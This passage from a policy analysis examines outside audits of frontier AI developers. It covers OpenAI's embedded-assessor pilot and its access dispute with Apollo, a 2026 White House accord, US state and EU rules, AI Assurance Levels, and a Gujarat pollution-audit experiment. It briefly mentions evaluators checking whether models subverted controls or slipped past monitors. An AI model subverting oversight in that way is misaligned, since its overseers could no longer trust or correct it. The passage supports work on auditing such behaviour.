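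OpenAI also controls which employees can talk to the assessors. If an employee without advance approval contacts them, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees point out what evaluators miss. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

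More contact could bias evaluators, because people who spend months in a company's offices and rely on its staff to explain how things work may come to share the staff's view of which risks are serious. Bank supervision has had a similar problem. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stations examiners at large banks, and a review it commissioned after the 2008 crisis found them too deferential. Short assignments reduce this risk but give newcomers less time to learn how a frontier developer works. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually delay moves between an examiner and the organisation examined, so they do more to keep evaluators from favouring a client in the hope of a job than to keep them from gradually adopting its outlook.

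METR, another of the assessors, has more freedom in one respect. OpenAI chose the run METR will examine, its largest reinforcement-learning run to date, but intends to let METR set its own priorities within that run as it looks for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors missed. The other two assessors are Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce said its pilot offered nothing comparable to employee-level access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

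### The December dispute

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about the terms of their agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, also quotes Chen as disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks.

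The two statements may be partly compatible. OpenAI's published list of access covered the first stage of Apollo's work, and Chen was also talking about initial access. The list included unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could at most answer the question about training, and only for the part it saw. It could not determine whether models had subverted controls in internal use, because the records of that use come from a different stage than training. Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo had set out to check, and was less than OpenAI had announced.

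Apollo's willingness to complain is evidence against the simplest worry about paid evaluators, that they will keep quiet to please the client. Apollo had also said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, but it accepted them anyway. By early December it was still negotiating with OpenAI over what its six evaluators would be allowed to see.

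## The White House accord and the laws that create demand

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page agreement, now known as the White House accord, that commits each company to work with an outside auditor. The six are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

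### What the six companies promised

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four commitments:

- Internal controls will monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into systems.
- An internal team will check that the controls work and that problems get fixed.
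- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The accord's commitment on outside auditors, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), covers only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer decides that its monitor should review one percent of what its models do internally, an auditor who finds the monitor reviewing one percent would conclude that it is operating as intended. A SOC 2 examination also starts from the company's own description of its controls, but the accountant measures them against criteria written by the accounting profession. The accord has no such criteria yet, though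 the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

The text allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could seemingly satisfy it by using either an accounting-style firm that doesn't test models or a firm like Irregular that doesn't examine how the company is run. OpenAI could perhaps count one of the four organisations in its embedded pilot as its auditor or evaluator.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs, met the six companies and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

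| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced a roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have standards to audit against. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but would then be checking its own work.

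Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce the commitments when the companies signed. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the December schedule added no penalties for missing these dates. The commitments also set no deadline for auditors to finish, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive its first report in 2028 without breaking any promise. None of the four commitments requires publication, so the company could share the report only with its board.

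There is also no rule on who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that rules would protect the public and keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest. Desai's firm, Schellman, provides accredited AI assurance services, and an accreditation rule would favour firms that are already accredited. The point about undercutting is still right, because a thorough auditor charges more, and a client who mainly wants a clean report would rather have a less thorough audit.

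By early December no appointment under the accord had been widely reported. The accord may not create much new work at first, since the companies already take some of these measures or had previously promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord's text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump praised the companies' self-policing and told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, a difficulty that is as much a reason to train more auditors as to do without them.

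### Laws that require an audit and laws that ask about one

Illinois goes furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must separately publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it annually, which gives the auditor written promises to check. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the bill's wording, so its support is to be expected. Still, a yearly audit required by law is clearly a stronger source of demand than anything in the accord. The act makes developers the customers of private auditors, whereas Ho saw mandatory audits as competition.

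California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose their use of third-party evaluators, but not to hire any. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could say so and comply, though this may embarrass it if its rivals all name outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

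New York's RAISE Act follows the California model after amendments that the governor negotiated. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to commission an audit.

Other new state laws deal with the supply of auditors. California's AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, while SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill. Most big developers have their headquarters in California, so its registry could determine who may do the audits that Illinois requires. But registration doesn't prove competence. Transparency Coalition points out that the only generally recognised American framework for AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology,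 is voluntary and dates from 2023.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require an outside evaluator. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, calls for outside evaluation, and developers can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the Code has legal backing that the accord lacks.

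Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model that may pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market or society. A signatory can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. It can also skip the test if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. The second exception is reasonable, but it weakens the requirement where qualified evaluators are scarce.

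The Code is unusually specific about access. Evaluators should get what they need for the particular test, which can include a version of the model with few safeguards, its internal activations, its raw outputs and information about its training. The Code gives at least 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, whereas Irregular usually has two or three days before a release. After release, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model. The evaluators still have to find somebody to pay their wages, so this part of the Code creates more opportunities for nonprofits and universities than for businesses.

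Congress has passed no law that requires audits of frontier models. In September Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to legislation. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and federal law would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. If the final version overrode the Illinois act without providing an equivalent, it would remove the clearest legal demand for audits in the United States.

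Demand could also come from customers. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to promote independent audits. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, and that large customers and insurers could push developers towards audits where governments don't. SOC 2 spread in much the same way, but no known contract yet requires such audits for frontier AI.

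### What a full audit would involve

In January 2026 Brundage and his co-authors proposed a scale for rating how thorough an audit is. They define an audit as requiring deep and secure access to non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. At the levels in between, the auditor stays longer, sees more and relies less on the company's word.

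Suppose a developer claims that its monitor checks every internal use of its newest model. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the policy, interview the engineers who run the monitor and look through logs the company provided. The auditor could then conclude that the evidence it saw supported the claim during the weeks of the audit. If somebody had left out one research team's logs, the auditor would probably never find out.

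At AAL-4 the auditor would need its own way to check continuously how much computing the company was doing and whether the logs covered all of it. It could then say that the company was very unlikely to be hiding a significant use of the model. Two rival governments might want that kind of assurance from each other before they agreed to limit AI development. AAL-4 would probably require tools that nobody has built yet, and few companies would accept such intrusion voluntarily. Brundage and his co-authors treat AAL-1 as a starting point for the industry and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for its most advanced developers.

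The scale is useful because the word "audit" in the accord could mean almost anything. If companies had to state the level of their audit, a board member or a customer could tell a two-week review from a year-long investigation. But the levels describe how thoroughly the auditor investigated and don't define how much risk is acceptable, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with little doubt that a company follows its safety policy even if that policy is poor.

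Evaluators are also limited in what they can measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people agree on little about the main risks and how they might arise. More access helps an auditor find out whether the monitor was on, but it helps much less in predicting whether a model that behaved well in every test will keep doing so.

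### Choosing and paying the auditor

The accord leaves each company to choose its own auditor and, presumably, to pay it. Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that auditors have a reputation to protect. Transparency Coalition cites the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, as evidence that a single fraud can destroy an auditing firm, but that risk did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

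The best evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay their own auditors comes from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat required many factories to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. The factory chose and paid the auditor, which sent its readings to the state pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year trial, run with the regulator, at 473 factories.

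The researchers left 240 factories under the old rules and changed several things at once for the other 233. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid every auditor the same fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of about a fifth of the factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

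Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust in smoke. The true figure was 59 percent. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference didn't come from the new group happening to have more honest auditors. Factories also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the drop concentrated among the worst polluters.

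The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial doesn't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without the re-checks might have produced independent auditors who put in little effort.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the accord, proposes a similar design for AI. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, but the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each job, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract.

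The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing all the technical work themselves. This only partly solves the problem, because if the White House can pressure an agency that tests models, it can also pressure one that decides who may test them. The opt-in fee is another weakness, because the developer with the most to hide has the most reason to stay out, unless the law or its customers penalize it for doing so.

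A more modest version would need no new agency. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled, separately managed fund, which would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors funding something together. Assessors would qualify on criteria such as a record in red-teaming and good internal security, and would use approved methods that could change with the technology.

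The Gujarat result applies to AI best on the question of incentives. The auditors knew how to measure pollution, but their clients preferred low readings, so they reported low readings until someone else paid them and might check their work. AI evaluators are in much the same position, and there is no good reason to assume that caring about safety makes them immune. Many do care, and Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI shows that a hired evaluator can resist, but the rules for a market have to work even for the auditors who care least.

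Gujarat's remedy is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates and an instrument to measure them, so an engineer could return to the same chimney and catch a false reading. Somebody can likewise rerun an AI evaluator's tests or reread the transcripts, as Anthropic did after Irregular's breaches, and can check whether a monitor was really switched on. But no measurement can be repeated to check the claim that catastrophic risk is low. Honest experts may disagree about it, and an auditor whose pay depended on matching a second expert would learn to write whatever most experts already believed.

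Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. One environmental firm could measure a chimney about as well as another. AI evaluators are more specialised. Apollo focuses on scheming and Irregular on cyberattacks, so choosing between them at random would often send the wrong specialists. Once a clearinghouse had excluded everyone with shares in a developer or a recent job there, it might have one qualified candidate left. Having the clearinghouse choose instead of the developer would still preserve much of the benefit, but a firm that knows it is the only candidate has less reason to fear a re-check.

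The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a factory, which is probably why more truthful reports led to less pollution. Under the accord, the report goes to a committee of the company's board. Even if an honest auditor paid from a neutral pool told that committee that the controls don't work, the committee could choose not to act.

The pooled fee and the re-checks could work soonest, because neither requires many interchangeable firms. Six companies have already agreed to meet regularly about standards. They could pay into one fund, whose managers would hire a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the first one's tests. The companies would have to give the second evaluator access to the same models and records, which no one can currently force them to do.
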